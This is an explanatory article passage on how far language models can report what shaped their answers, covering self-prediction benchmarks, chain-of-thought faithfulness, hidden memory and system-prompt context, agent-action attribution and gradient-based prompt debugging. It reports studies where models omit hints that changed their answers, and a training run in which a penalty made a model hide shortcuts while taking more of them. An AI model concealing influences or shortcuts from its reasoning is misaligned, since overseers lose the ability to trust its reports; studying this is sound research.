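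The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147 over the nine question types. Skill didn't follow general capability, and some small and mid-sized models showed more of it than several stronger ones when asked whether an edit would change the answer. Letting the models think for longer helped some families and hurt others. Rewording the questions made little difference, changing the average score of six commercial models on five of the question types by at most 0.02.

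Even 0.147 may overstate the model's skill. For two of the nine types, writing an edit and predicting the full output, the dummy predictor scores zero, so everything the model gets right counts as skill. Zeng and colleagues publish separate figures for three open models, which show how much this affects the score. The table also includes figures for the same models after training, which are discussed below.

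| Model | All nine types, untrained | All nine types, trained | Other seven types, untrained | Other seven types, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.104 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | −0.027 | −0.001 |

On the seven types where the dummy predictor is a meaningful baseline, none of the untrained models beat it on average. This standard is harsh because the dummy predictor uses the actual rate at which the model's answers change, which a user normally doesn't know. The scoring also counts replies in the wrong format as complete failures.

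Another weakness of the comparison of 18 models is that it ran each prompt only once. Some of the changes that the models failed to predict may have been random, and so impossible to predict. Zeng and colleagues found that more runs barely altered the result, but they checked this only for Llama-3.1-8B, which had no skill at predicting changes to begin with.

### Two wrong predictions

In one example, which has enough runs to be convincing, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the task is to find their combined weight. The correct answer is 623 pounds. Zeng and colleagues added a remark that Alex's recorded weight in this dataset is 497 pounds, one less than the calculation gives. GPT-5.5 switched its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10.

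When asked whether the remark would change their answer, both models said no and explained that they would rely on the stated relationship and ignore the remark. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction for the same reason, and it was right, since it switched in only 3 of 10 runs. The three models behaved very differently but described themselves in nearly the same way. They probably described what a sensible person would do with a contradictory remark, and only Claude Opus 4.7's behavior fit that description.

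The question about components would be more useful to users who maintain long prompts. To test it, Zeng and colleagues had another model divide a prompt into three parts, removed each in turn, and counted how often the answer changed. They then asked the model being tested which part mattered most. One prompt asked how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle if one places four pieces a minute and the other places half as many. It ended with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the correct answer, 1, in all five runs.

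| Part removed | Answers in five runs | Share changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The size of the puzzle and the two speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| The request for an answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| The instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

Claude never followed the instruction to give a smaller number. When asked what influenced its answer, it still named that instruction, reasoning that it would push the answer below 1. A prompt writer who believed this report would have spent their time on the only part of the prompt that had no effect.

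The measurement of what influenced Claude's answer is also open to question here. The puzzle's size and the two speeds look unimportant only because Claude also tends to guess 1 when it has no figures. If the puzzle had taken seven hours, removing the figures would probably have changed every answer. Claude's report was wrong on any reading, but a model that named the figures would also have been marked wrong, even though most people would have agreed with its report.

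### What training improves

Zeng and colleagues also trained the three open models on self-modeling questions. They took prompts from about 100 other datasets, had another model write edits, ran the edited prompts to see what happened, and rewarded correct reports. After training, average skill rose for all three models (see the table above), but on the seven harder types they only matched the dummy predictor. When asked simply whether an edit would change the answer, all three scored slightly below it.

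Part of the gain was better formatting. A model's score is the share of its replies that a program can read, $p$, times the quality of those replies, $q$. If the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after training, the part of the gain that comes from quality is

$$\frac{p_0+p_1}{2}\,(q_1-q_0)$$

which is the Shapley value again, with two players. Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 and $q$ from 0.7 to 0.8. The score rises by 0.30, of which quality contributes 0.075, or a quarter. In the experiment, quality contributed 88% of the gain for Qwen3-8B, whose gain was the smallest, but only 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 38% for GPT-OSS-20B.

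Zeng and colleagues don't call the improvement introspection. If a model had special access to its own workings, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They tested this by having models predict each other's behaviour. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were each the best predictor of their own behaviour, but Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. General ability and knowledge of how language models react to edits may explain much of the success. If so, a user might learn as much by asking a second, stronger model what the first one would do.

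*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for self-knowledge on a narrower task. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the end, such as "Hint: B". The hint changed about half the answers. They then trained a copy of the model to report whether the hint changed the answer and what the answer would be without it.

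| Who predicts the effect of the hint on Qwen3-8B | Fully correct reports |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |

This is the best evidence against the claim in Sarkar's title. A language model can learn to report correctly how part of the input affected an answer, and it learned this about itself better than another model learned it about the first. Sarkar could reply that the trained model has only learned to predict an experiment's outcome and still can't observe its own mechanism, but a correct prediction is enough for a user who wants to know whether the hint mattered.

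Without training, however, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, which supports Sarkar's practical advice. The trained version learned about one kind of hint in one kind of question, and users of a commercial chatbot can't tell whether its maker has trained it this way.

There is little evidence about the newest models. The most recent ones in these tests are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their makers have released stronger ones since. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, because larger models succeeded more often when asked to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. But one way of prompting made the edits less faithful, in that they changed the decision less often, even though they were smaller and closer to what people would pick, and so more plausible.

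### Reasoning written before the answer

In the example about Grace and Alex, the reasoning was more informative than the prediction. While answering the edited question, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote that they would use the recorded weight even though it conflicted with the calculation. A user who read this would have known at once where 622 came from. Mayne and colleagues also found that reasoning written before the answer helps to predict a model's behaviour, as explanations do.

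A model's reasoning can also omit something that influenced its answer. The standard test is to add a cue to the prompt and examine the cases where the answer switches to match it. *Inference-Time-Compute* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used the cue "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If the answer switches to D and the reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has omitted an influence.

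*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports the best-known version of this test, which used several kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models usually gave other reasons for the answer instead. Li and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as finding that no model ever reports a hint.

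A model's written reasoning can leave out a hint that influenced its answer because nothing forces that reasoning to be complete. The model computes each word from the whole context, so a hint can make one option more likely at every step without being mentioned. Training typically rewards a correct final answer and gives no extra reward for listing everything that contributed to it.

Training can also remove an influence from a model's written reasoning without removing it from the model's behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the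 reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of how many shortcuts the model took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any product. Google also compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. That is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts in the first run. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Users can't check which companies follow this policy, and when a model's reasoning mentions nothing suspicious, they can't tell whether there was anything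 to mention.

Developers could reward honest accounts instead. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds a piece of text to a prompt, checks whether it changes the decision, and rewards the model for mentioning the text only if the decision changed. The aim is a high correlation between how much the text influences the decision and whether the model mentions it. Penalising only omissions would not work, because a model could avoid the penalty by listing every part of the prompt in every explanation.

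### Testing what the model says

A self-explanation is best treated as a hypothesis that the user can test by editing the prompt. For example, if the model gives the rude waiter as its reason, the user can delete the sentence about the waiter and compare repeated runs with and without it.

It is better to ask for the explanation after the answer than in the original prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that requesting an explanation changes the prompt and can make a model's answers worse. Explanations also vary between runs, so asking two or three times may produce more possible influences to test.

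Users can also ask for the edit directly, then test it as written: "What is the smallest change to my message that would change your advice?" The three small open models that Zeng and colleagues examined wrote edits that worked 49% to 57% of the time before any training. That is far from reliable, but good for a guess that takes one more message.

A user who tests only the reasons the model gives will never find the ones it leaves out. GPT-5.2's explanation of the driving dilemma would have passed many tests, because the principle it named sounds like a reason to drive straight on. The user therefore needs to try at least one edit the model did not suggest, preferably to something that should not matter, such as a name, a gender or somebody's stated opinion.

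When results are already available, they are usually a better guide than the model's account. In another experiment by Zeng and colleagues, one model rated chatbot answers according to vague instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve those instructions over five rounds. Opus saw either the ratings with their errors or the rating model's description of how it decided. The ratings led to better instructions with every untrained rating model, including three Claude models. The descriptions often named conflicts between the instructions that had not affected the ratings, and Opus then revised the instructions to fix those conflicts.

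## Tracing the influence of text the user did not write

The tests so far change text that the tester can see. In a chat product, the rest of the context can come from:

- the system prompt
- custom instructions, which the user may have written months ago and forgotten
- saved memories, and notes that the product compiles from past chats
- files and email in connected accounts
- web pages and other documents that the product retrieves for the question
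- results from tools, such as a calendar or a booking system

Some of this text contains facts that the model could not have learned in training. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 about US export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models in June 2026. According to the passage, Claude learns of these events "only from this notice". Other hidden text affects only style. For example, Willison quotes an instruction in OpenAI's coding tool Codex never to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

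### Why a test of the visible message can mislead

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives an example of an outdated memory. A user asks for takeaway food that is still available tonight. ChatGPT has a note that the user is in Singapore, where it is 5:19 a.m., and suggests places there that are open all night. With an updated memory, it suggests restaurants near the user's home in California. The user's message doesn't mention a place, so rewording it wouldn't show the user where Singapore came from.

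Hidden text can also make part of the message look unimportant. Suppose a user's message mentions a shellfish allergy that is also in ChatGPT's memory. If the user deletes the allergy from the message, the model will probably still advise against a seafood restaurant, and the user may conclude that the allergy had no effect. The two refund instructions caused the same problem, but the prompt writer could see both of them.

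Editing a prompt can also change which hidden text the model receives. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT doesn't search the user's history for every response, and it may use remembered details such as location or diet to improve a web search. A small rewording could therefore bring in a different past chat or different web pages. In that case, the rewording affects the answer only by changing what else the model reads.

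Memory also weakens the usual precaution of starting a new conversation for every run. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves topics while the user is still chatting, and that the next conversation can already draw on them. If the edited version of a prompt mentions that the user has moved to Oslo, Claude may also have that fact in later runs of the original version. The answers to the two versions would then differ less than they would without memory, and the user would underestimate the effect of the edit.

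### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show their users

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes memory sources, a feature introduced in May 2026. When ChatGPT personalises a reply, it may list sources below it, which can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. Depending on the source, the user can open it or mark it as relevant or not relevant. The user can also correct or delete saved memories and delete past chats.

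Deleting one source doesn't always remove the information. A saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a fact less often but leaves the original in place. To remove a fact completely, the user has to check the saved memories, the memory summary, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps.

OpenAI warns that memory sources "may not show every factor that shaped an answer". For example, the list may include some of the most relevant past chats but leave out others that ChatGPT searched and used. OpenAI doesn't name the system prompt among the kinds of source. Neither the announcement nor the help page explains how ChatGPT chooses what to list.

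The list could come from the model or from a record of what the software put in the context. The technology news site VentureBeat describes it as "model-reported context", separate from the retrieval logs that companies keep for their own systems, and warns that the two may disagree. If the model writes the list, it is a self-explanation and can be wrong in the same ways as other self-explanations. A list compiled from a log would be much more reliable about what the model received, but it still couldn't show how each item affected the answer.

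Claude keeps its memory as short files, one for each topic, which users can read, edit and delete in the settings. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announces that Cowork, a product for handing over longer tasks, now uses the same memory, so a detail from a work project can turn up in a chat. When Claude searches past chats, the search is visible in the conversation, and the reply links to the chats it refers to. Anthropic's help page describes no such link for the memory files, so users can read all of them but may not be able to tell which ones Claude used for a particular reply.

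Gemini may show the label "Previous chats" or "Your saved info" below a response. Google warns in both *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* and *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that Gemini sometimes displays these labels incorrectly. For connected sources such as Gmail, Google promises only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the information it used.

### Which companies publish their system prompts

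In *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025), part of its comparison of AI companies, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their chat products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. The institute's earlier edition, from July, said that xAI began publishing its prompts after an incident in May 2025, and that DeepSeek did not disclose the prompt for its own hosted service. In April 2026, however, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat systems. xAI may have stopped publishing its prompts by then, or Willison may not have counted it.

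Users can explain some odd replies without any testing by reading published prompts. If Claude says it doesn't know how many messages a plan allows, it is probably following an instruction in the prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude Opus 5. That prompt directs the model to say it doesn't know and to refer such questions to the support site.

But Anthropic doesn't publish everything. When Willison asked Claude about a rule that was missing from the published text, it replied that its context contained further blocks for whichever features were switched on, including memory, past chats, web search and file creation. This is the model's own report, but reporting what is in the context is easier than explaining an answer. The reply also fits Willison's earlier finding, cited by the Future of Life Institute, that the published prompts left out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

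Someone with API access can test a published prompt by sending it as the system prompt, with and without one paragraph, and comparing repeated answers. The result applies only roughly to the chat product, because the published prompt lacks some blocks of text that the product includes. A user who can't see the system prompt can still fairly compare two versions of their own message, because both are sent with the same hidden instructions as long as the company doesn't change them partway through. The effect of an edit might be different under other instructions.

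### Three things a list of sources could mean

An item's appearance in a list of sources could mean that the item was available to the model, that the product retrieved it for this answer, or that it changed the answer. The table applies each meaning to a saved note that a user is vegetarian.

| Claim | What it means | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available | The product has stored the note and could use it | The memory settings |
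| Retrieved | The note was in the context for this answer | A visible search, or an accurate list of sources |
| Changed the answer | Without the note, the answers would have been different | Repeated runs with and without the note |

OpenAI's help page describes the listed items as information that "contributed to personalization". That sounds like the third claim, but OpenAI doesn't report removing each item to see whether the answer changes. None of the three claims establishes that an item supports the answer, since an item can influence an answer without supporting it.

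A reply can mention a memory that made little difference to it. In another example in *Dreaming*, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. ChatGPT remembers that they like wildlife photography and need strong air conditioning. It recommends the Cloud Forest and Flower Dome at Gardens by the Bay, explaining that they suit this user because they are climate-controlled and good for photography. Without any memory, ChatGPT recommends the same two attractions for the first day. The memory seems to have changed other parts of the plan, since only the personalised version includes a day of wildlife parks. OpenAI shows just one answer with memory and one without, so some of the differences may be random.

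### Comparing answers with memory on and off

ChatGPT makes it fairly easy to repeat a message with and without memory. A temporary chat doesn't create or update memories, and the user can choose at the start whether it uses existing ones.

Suppose the vegetarian user sends the same request for a quick dinner recipe in twenty temporary chats, alternating between chats with personalisation and chats with the "Unpersonalized" setting, ten of each. If all ten personalised recipes are meatless, compared with four of the other ten, the permutation test gives a p-value of about 1%, so something in the hidden text probably affects the recipes.

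This doesn't yet show that the note was responsible, because the "Unpersonalized" setting also switches off custom instructions and plugins. To test the note, the user can leave personalisation on and delete only the note. If the number of meatless recipes falls from ten to about four, the note accounts for most of the effect. If it stays at ten, the result is ambiguous, because ChatGPT may have learned the same thing from old chats about recipes. OpenAI also warns that deletions can take time to work, so the note may still affect a test run immediately afterwards.

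A less destructive test is to paste the note into the message in an unpersonalised chat. If the number of meatless recipes rises from four to ten, the note is enough to produce the effect. But the model may give more weight to text in the message than to the same text in memory, so the test doesn't show that the note had this effect in the original answer.

The other two products need slightly different steps. Gemini has an option called "Try without personalization", which regenerates a personalised reply without the personal information. Using it once gives only one run of each version. Users who want repeated runs can turn off Personal Intelligence, Google's personalisation feature, in an individual chat. They should do this before the first message, because Gemini can still use anything earlier in the chat. Turning it off doesn't stop Gemini from saving the chat and using it to personalise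 later ones.

Claude users can pause memory, which stops Claude from using old memories or adding new ones. Searches of past chats have a separate switch, which also has to be off. Incognito chats are a less certain comparison, because Anthropic's help page says that Claude doesn't save or search them but doesn't say whether Claude ignores its existing memory during them. One advantage of Claude is that users can test a single item by editing one memory file, running the test and restoring the original text.

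The same approach works for retrieved pages. The user can compare answers with web search on and off, or turn search off and paste in all the pages but one.

### Which part of an agent's history led to an action

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as looking up a booking, reading the airline's rules and cancelling the flight. Every step adds text to the context. By the time the agent acts, most of the context may be text that the user neither wrote nor read.

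To trace an action, researchers split the history into components, usually one for each user message, model response, retrieved memory or tool result, and score how much each contributed. One way is ablation scoring, which removes a component from the full history. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, instead reveal the history one component at a time and record how much more likely the action becomes:

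$$g_i = \log p(a \mid c_1,\dots,c_i) - \log p(a \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

Here $a$ is the action and $c_i$ is the $i$-th component. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent immediately issues a refund. Suppose the probability of a refund is 2% after the customer's message, 40% after the agent retrieves a memory that past refunds earned high ratings, and 50% after it sees the tracking data. The memory's score is $\log(0.40/0.02) = 3.0$ and the tracking data's is $\log(0.50/0.40) = 0.2$, so the memory is the most likely cause of the refund.

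Qian and colleagues then score the sentences within the most influential components. A sentence's score combines how much the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is removed and how close the log-probability with that sentence alone comes to the log-probability with the full text. In another case, a financial assistant that was supposed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 ergonomic chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user described how an expensive laptop had paid off. In the top sentence, the user said the laptop had helped them earn $800. Someone who tested only the question about the chair would have missed the earlier message's influence.

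But the evidence for the method is thin. Qian and colleagues built eight cases and ran them on one model, Llama-3.1-70B. All five human annotators had marked the method's top-scoring sentence 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. Those figures are consistent with 15 and 13 successes out of 16. The annotators marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

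Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two scoring methods on a much larger scale in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. Their benchmark contains 1,351 agent histories, each with one component labelled as the main cause of an action. The table shows how often each method ranked that component first.

| Action | Revealing components in order | Removing one component |
| --- | --- | --- |
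| Carrying out the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Ordinary task actions are the easiest to trace with the first method but the hardest with the second, contrary to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that they are consistently the easiest.

Distant causes are harder to find. Removing components identified the main cause of an unsafe action 85.2% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 36.8% of the time when there was at least one other step in between. For ordinary task actions, the rate fell from 100% to 12.0%, though the 100% means little because these histories typically contained only the system prompt and the user's request. The rate probably fell because the agent repeats the user's request in its own plans and tool calls, so removing the original message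 changes little.

Language models helped write the labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some histories have other plausible explanations. The scores therefore measure agreement with a reasonable reading of each history, which may differ from what caused the agent's actions.

### Why the answer depends on the question

Asking what caused an action can be too vague, because one action often contains several decisions. When an agent cancels reservation 4417, it decides to cancel something and it also picks a reservation. The probability of the action splits in the same way:

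$$\log p(\text{cancel 4417}) = \log p(\text{cancel}) + \log p(\text{4417} \mid \text{cancel})$$

Suppose that removing the airline's cancellation policy from the history lowers the probability of cancelling from 90% to 30%, which reduces the first term by 1.1. Removing the message that contains the reservation number lowers the probability of choosing the right reservation from 99% to 1%, which reduces the second term by 4.6. A score for the whole action therefore ranks the message far above the policy. That ranking suits someone tracing the source of the reservation number, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know why the agent treated the cancellation as allowed.

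In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) give the attribution method a specific question about an agent's action. Their benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 questions of four types: which policy an action followed, where a value in it came from, how an earlier failure affected it, and what led to unsafe behaviour. For each question, the method has to find the source, the place in the agent's history where the relevant rule or fact first appeared.

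The method doesn't need access to the agent's model. Small open models with 2 or 3 billion parameters process the finished history and compare the real action with an alternative that lacks the part in question, such as proceeding without that reservation number. The method then uses gradients to find which components most favour the real action, giving extra weight to words related to the question. If three small models rank the same component first, that component is the answer. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses among their top candidates.

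On 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1, this system found the labelled source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that simply read the history and answered the question, found it 60.4% of the time. The results differed greatly between types of question.

| Question | Small models together | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
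| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure affected it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe behaviour? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

An auditor would do better with the small models for checking compliance with a policy, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for tracing a wrong address. Most of the small models' errors about values came from choosing a later mention instead of the first. For example, they traced a ZIP code to a step where the agent reused it rather than to the earlier tool result that introduced it. Models stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.6 have since come out, so the small models may no longer lead overall.

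Liu and colleagues also asked a different type of question while keeping the history and the action the same. They scored each source by the reciprocal of its rank, so first place earns 1 and second place 0.5. For the original question, the correct source averaged 0.671. For the new question, that source's score fell to 0.355, while the source that was now correct scored 0.695. This test used only 40 histories, but the change is large and in the expected direction.

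A³Bench tests whether a method can trace information through a history, which is not quite the same as finding what the agent depended on. Liu and colleagues make this distinction, and one of their results illustrates it. On histories from the model Qwen3.5-9B, some small models were better than Qwen3.5-9B at finding the labelled sources, even though they often would have acted differently. That would be surprising if the labels captured what drove Qwen's choices. Some labels are also debatable, since reviewers initially flagged 17.6% of them because another source was plausible.

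A developer can check a suspected cause by replaying the history. They restore the context to the point just before the action, remove the suspected component, and run the agent's next step 20 times, then do the same with the full history for comparison. They should count how often the agent cancels any reservation if they are testing the policy, or how often it cancels reservation 4417 if they are testing the source of the number. If later steps repeat the removed information, the developer has to remove those repetitions too. The replays also need a simulated booking system, because an agent connected to the real one could cancel somebody's flight.

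## Debugging and redesigning a prompt

Finding out which text influenced a bad answer is only one step towards fixing the prompt. The whole process is a loop:

1. Reproduce the fault. Save the exact text that the model received, run it several times and record how often the bad answer appears.
2. Locate an influential segment by deleting suspects, scoring every segment or asking the model.
3. Form a hypothesis about why that segment causes the fault.
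4. Make one edit that should remove the fault if the hypothesis is right.
5. Rerun the failing case as many times as before.
6. Run the new prompt on other cases, including ones that the old prompt handled well.

Saving the exact text matters because the fault may lie outside the instructions. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight developers change prompts in their software. One was building an agent to play a video game. Rewording the instructions would not have fixed some of the agent's errors, because they came from code that included hidden levels in the description of the game.

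The last step is to compare the results case by case. If a prompt passes 24 of 30 test cases before an edit and 26 after it, the edit may have repaired five cases and broken three. The author should read those three, since one of the answers could be a promise of a refund that the company never offers. It also helps to set some cases aside until the end, because editing a prompt twenty times against the same 30 cases will partly fit it to those cases.

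### Sequence Salience and gradient scores

People who run a model on their own hardware can find influential text without deleting anything. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets the user click on part of the model's answer and see a heatmap of the preceding text. It is part of the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), Google's open-source software for examining models.

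The scores come from gradients. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and let $L$ be the loss, which is minus the log-probability of the selected part of the answer. The gradient $g_i$ records how fast $L$ would change if each number in $e_i$ changed slightly. Sequence Salience offers two ways to turn this list into one score:

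$$\text{GradNorm}_i = \|g_i\|_2 \qquad\qquad \text{Grad·Input}_i = g_i \cdot e_i$$

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with gradients of 0.3 and 0.4. The first score would be $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2} = 0.5$, and the second would be $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The first measures how sensitive the answer is to the token and is never negative. The second roughly estimates the loss minus what it would be if the embedding were all zeros, so it can be positive or negative.

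A single gradient calculation scores every token, whereas ablation needs a new prompt for each segment. But the calculation traces the loss back through every layer to the embeddings, and a vendor's API doesn't return the resulting gradients. Even with an open model, someone has to add code to record them.

A gradient also measures the effect of a tiny nudge, which can differ greatly from the effect of a deletion. When a model assigns its answer a probability close to 1, small nudges hardly change the loss, so even a word whose deletion would reverse the answer can get a low score. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most such scores don't causally predict what a model will do, and treat them as hints about where to look.

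Sequence Salience scores a word, line, sentence, paragraph or user-defined pattern by adding up the scores of its tokens. With GradNorm, this favours long segments. Thirty tokens that score 0.1 each add up to 3.0, while four tokens that score 0.5 each add up to 2.0. Tenney and colleagues say that this caused no major trouble in their examples, but they did not test it systematically.

### A wrong example in a menu prompt

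In the tool's main example, a developer wants the small model Gemma 2B to recommend dishes. The prompt contains three worked examples, each with a diner's likes and dislikes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. The developer tests the prompt with quiche Lorraine and a diner who likes cheese but can't eat eggs. The model correctly identifies eggs in the quiche but still recommends it: "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

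The developer clicked on this recommendation and looked at the heatmap by sentence. According to Learning Interpretability Tool's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a tutorial on the same case, the darkest segment was the instruction at the top, followed by the analysis lines of the worked examples. The darkest of those lines was about onion soup and correctly said that the diner dislikes onions, but the recommendation below it was "You have to try it", probably a copying error. After the developer corrected the recommendation in the example, the model's recommendation for the quiche was right too.

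The heatmap was useful, but it did not identify the error. The darkest analysis line was correct, and the developer found the mistake by reading the line after it. The heatmap looked much the same after the correction, so the only evidence that the edit had worked was the new answer. One answer is weak evidence, so the developer should run the quiche case repeatedly and also try dishes that suit the diner, in case the corrected prompt makes the model too cautious.

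### When the heatmap improves and the answer doesn't

The arithmetic example shows why a better-looking heatmap is a poor sign of success. A carnival booth earns $50 a day from popcorn and three times as much from cotton candy. Over five days it pays $30 in rent and $75 for ingredients, and the problem is to find how much money remains. The prompt already contained the intermediate results, $1,000 of income and $105 of costs. Gemma set up the subtraction correctly but answered 995 instead of 895.

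The heatmap shaded all the earlier results similarly. The developer suspected that the calculation notes in the prompt, such as "<<50*3=150>>", were distracting the model, and removed them. The heatmap then concentrated on the numbers in the subtraction, as hoped, but the answer was still wrong. The larger Gemma 7B also got it wrong, with a similar heatmap. Tenney and colleagues conclude that the model may need a calculator rather than a reworded prompt.

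In another version of the menu prompt, the developer added two principles, including one to give clear advice about dietary restrictions. Moving them from the top of the prompt to just before the new dish changed the heatmap dramatically but barely changed the advice.

| Edit | Heatmap afterwards | Answer afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the onion soup recommendation | Much the same | Right instead of wrong |
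| Move the two principles | Very different | Similar advice, in fewer words |
| Remove the calculation notes | Focused on the right numbers | Still wrong |

The tool's developers chose these cases as illustrations and ran them on small models from 2024, so the cases can't show how often a gradient heatmap leads to the right edit, or whether it would help with a current frontier model. Google still recommends the tool for its open Gemma models in *Prompt debugging with LIT*, a page for developers.

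### Influence scores for prompts in practice

*PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared gradients with methods that suit closed models. Its tool can mask one token at a time and measure how much the answer's meaning, wording or log-probability changes. It then adds up the token scores to score words, sentences or prompt components, as Sequence Salience does.

To test the scores, they asked Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5 whether film reviews were positive or negative. They replaced the highest-scoring words in the prompt with random words and counted how often the answer flipped, then did the same with the lowest-scoring words. If the scoring method is good, replacing the highest-scoring words should flip many answers, and replacing the lowest-scoring words should flip few.

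| How the method scores a word | Llama-2: highest / lowest | GPT-3.5: highest / lowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in meaning (text only) | 68% / 29% | 70% / 8% |
| Change in shared words (text only) | 53% / 38% | 55% / 5% |
| Change in log-probability | 60% / 37% | 63% / 9% |
| Gradients, weighted by the model's confidence | 68% / 32% | not possible |

A method that needs only text did as well as gradients, which is encouraging for users of closed models, but the test is close to circular. When the whole answer is one word, a word in the prompt scores above zero only if masking it changes the answer, so the test mainly confirms that damaging the same words again changes the answer again. In a second test, Dong and colleagues added "Give a short answer" to prompts and checked whether that phrase scored higher when it shortened the answer more. The correlation was only 0.33 for Llama-2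 and 0.20 for GPT-3.5.

Ten professional developers then tried the tool with Llama-2. They agreed that its explanations were reasonable in 42 of 50 cases, and that it helped them understand a wrong classification in 27 of 40. In one misclassification, the model rated "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it" as positive, and the heatmap emphasised "fun movie". Ratings were lower for a 33-word coding prompt, and one participant said long prompts made the results hard to interpret. This is a serious limitation because people writing prompts most need help with long ones.

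Several participants liked using the scores to shorten prompts, but this is risky. One participant was requesting Python code and removed a low-scoring instruction not to use augmented assignment (shorthand such as "x += 1"). Participants reported whether the tool felt helpful for shortening prompts, but the study did not measure whether the shorter prompts worked as well. In a support assistant, a rule about threats of self-harm would score near zero in almost every conversation, and an author who deleted it for that reason would discover the mistake only when a user made such a threat.

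One participant asked to see the answers to the altered prompts as well as the scores. This would be easy to add because the tool has already collected those answers. They would show users how the output changed, not just how much.

*PromptAid* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that suggests synonyms, paraphrases and worked examples, and tests each new prompt on 20 items. Ten computer science students with little experience of language models found it easier than a plain text box. Three of them also asked for influence scores to show which words the model had relied on. Mishra and colleagues had left these out because gradients for large models take too much computation.

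More test items would probably have helped these students more than highlights. In the paper's demonstration, a user changes "label" to "topic" in a question used to sort news articles, and accuracy on 20 items rises from 60% to 70%. A paraphrase then raises it to 80%, for a total gain of four correct answers. Even if the edits corrected four answers and spoiled none, the p-value would be 12.5%, and the evidence is weaker still because the user picked the edits from several suggestions.

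### From one prompt to a design

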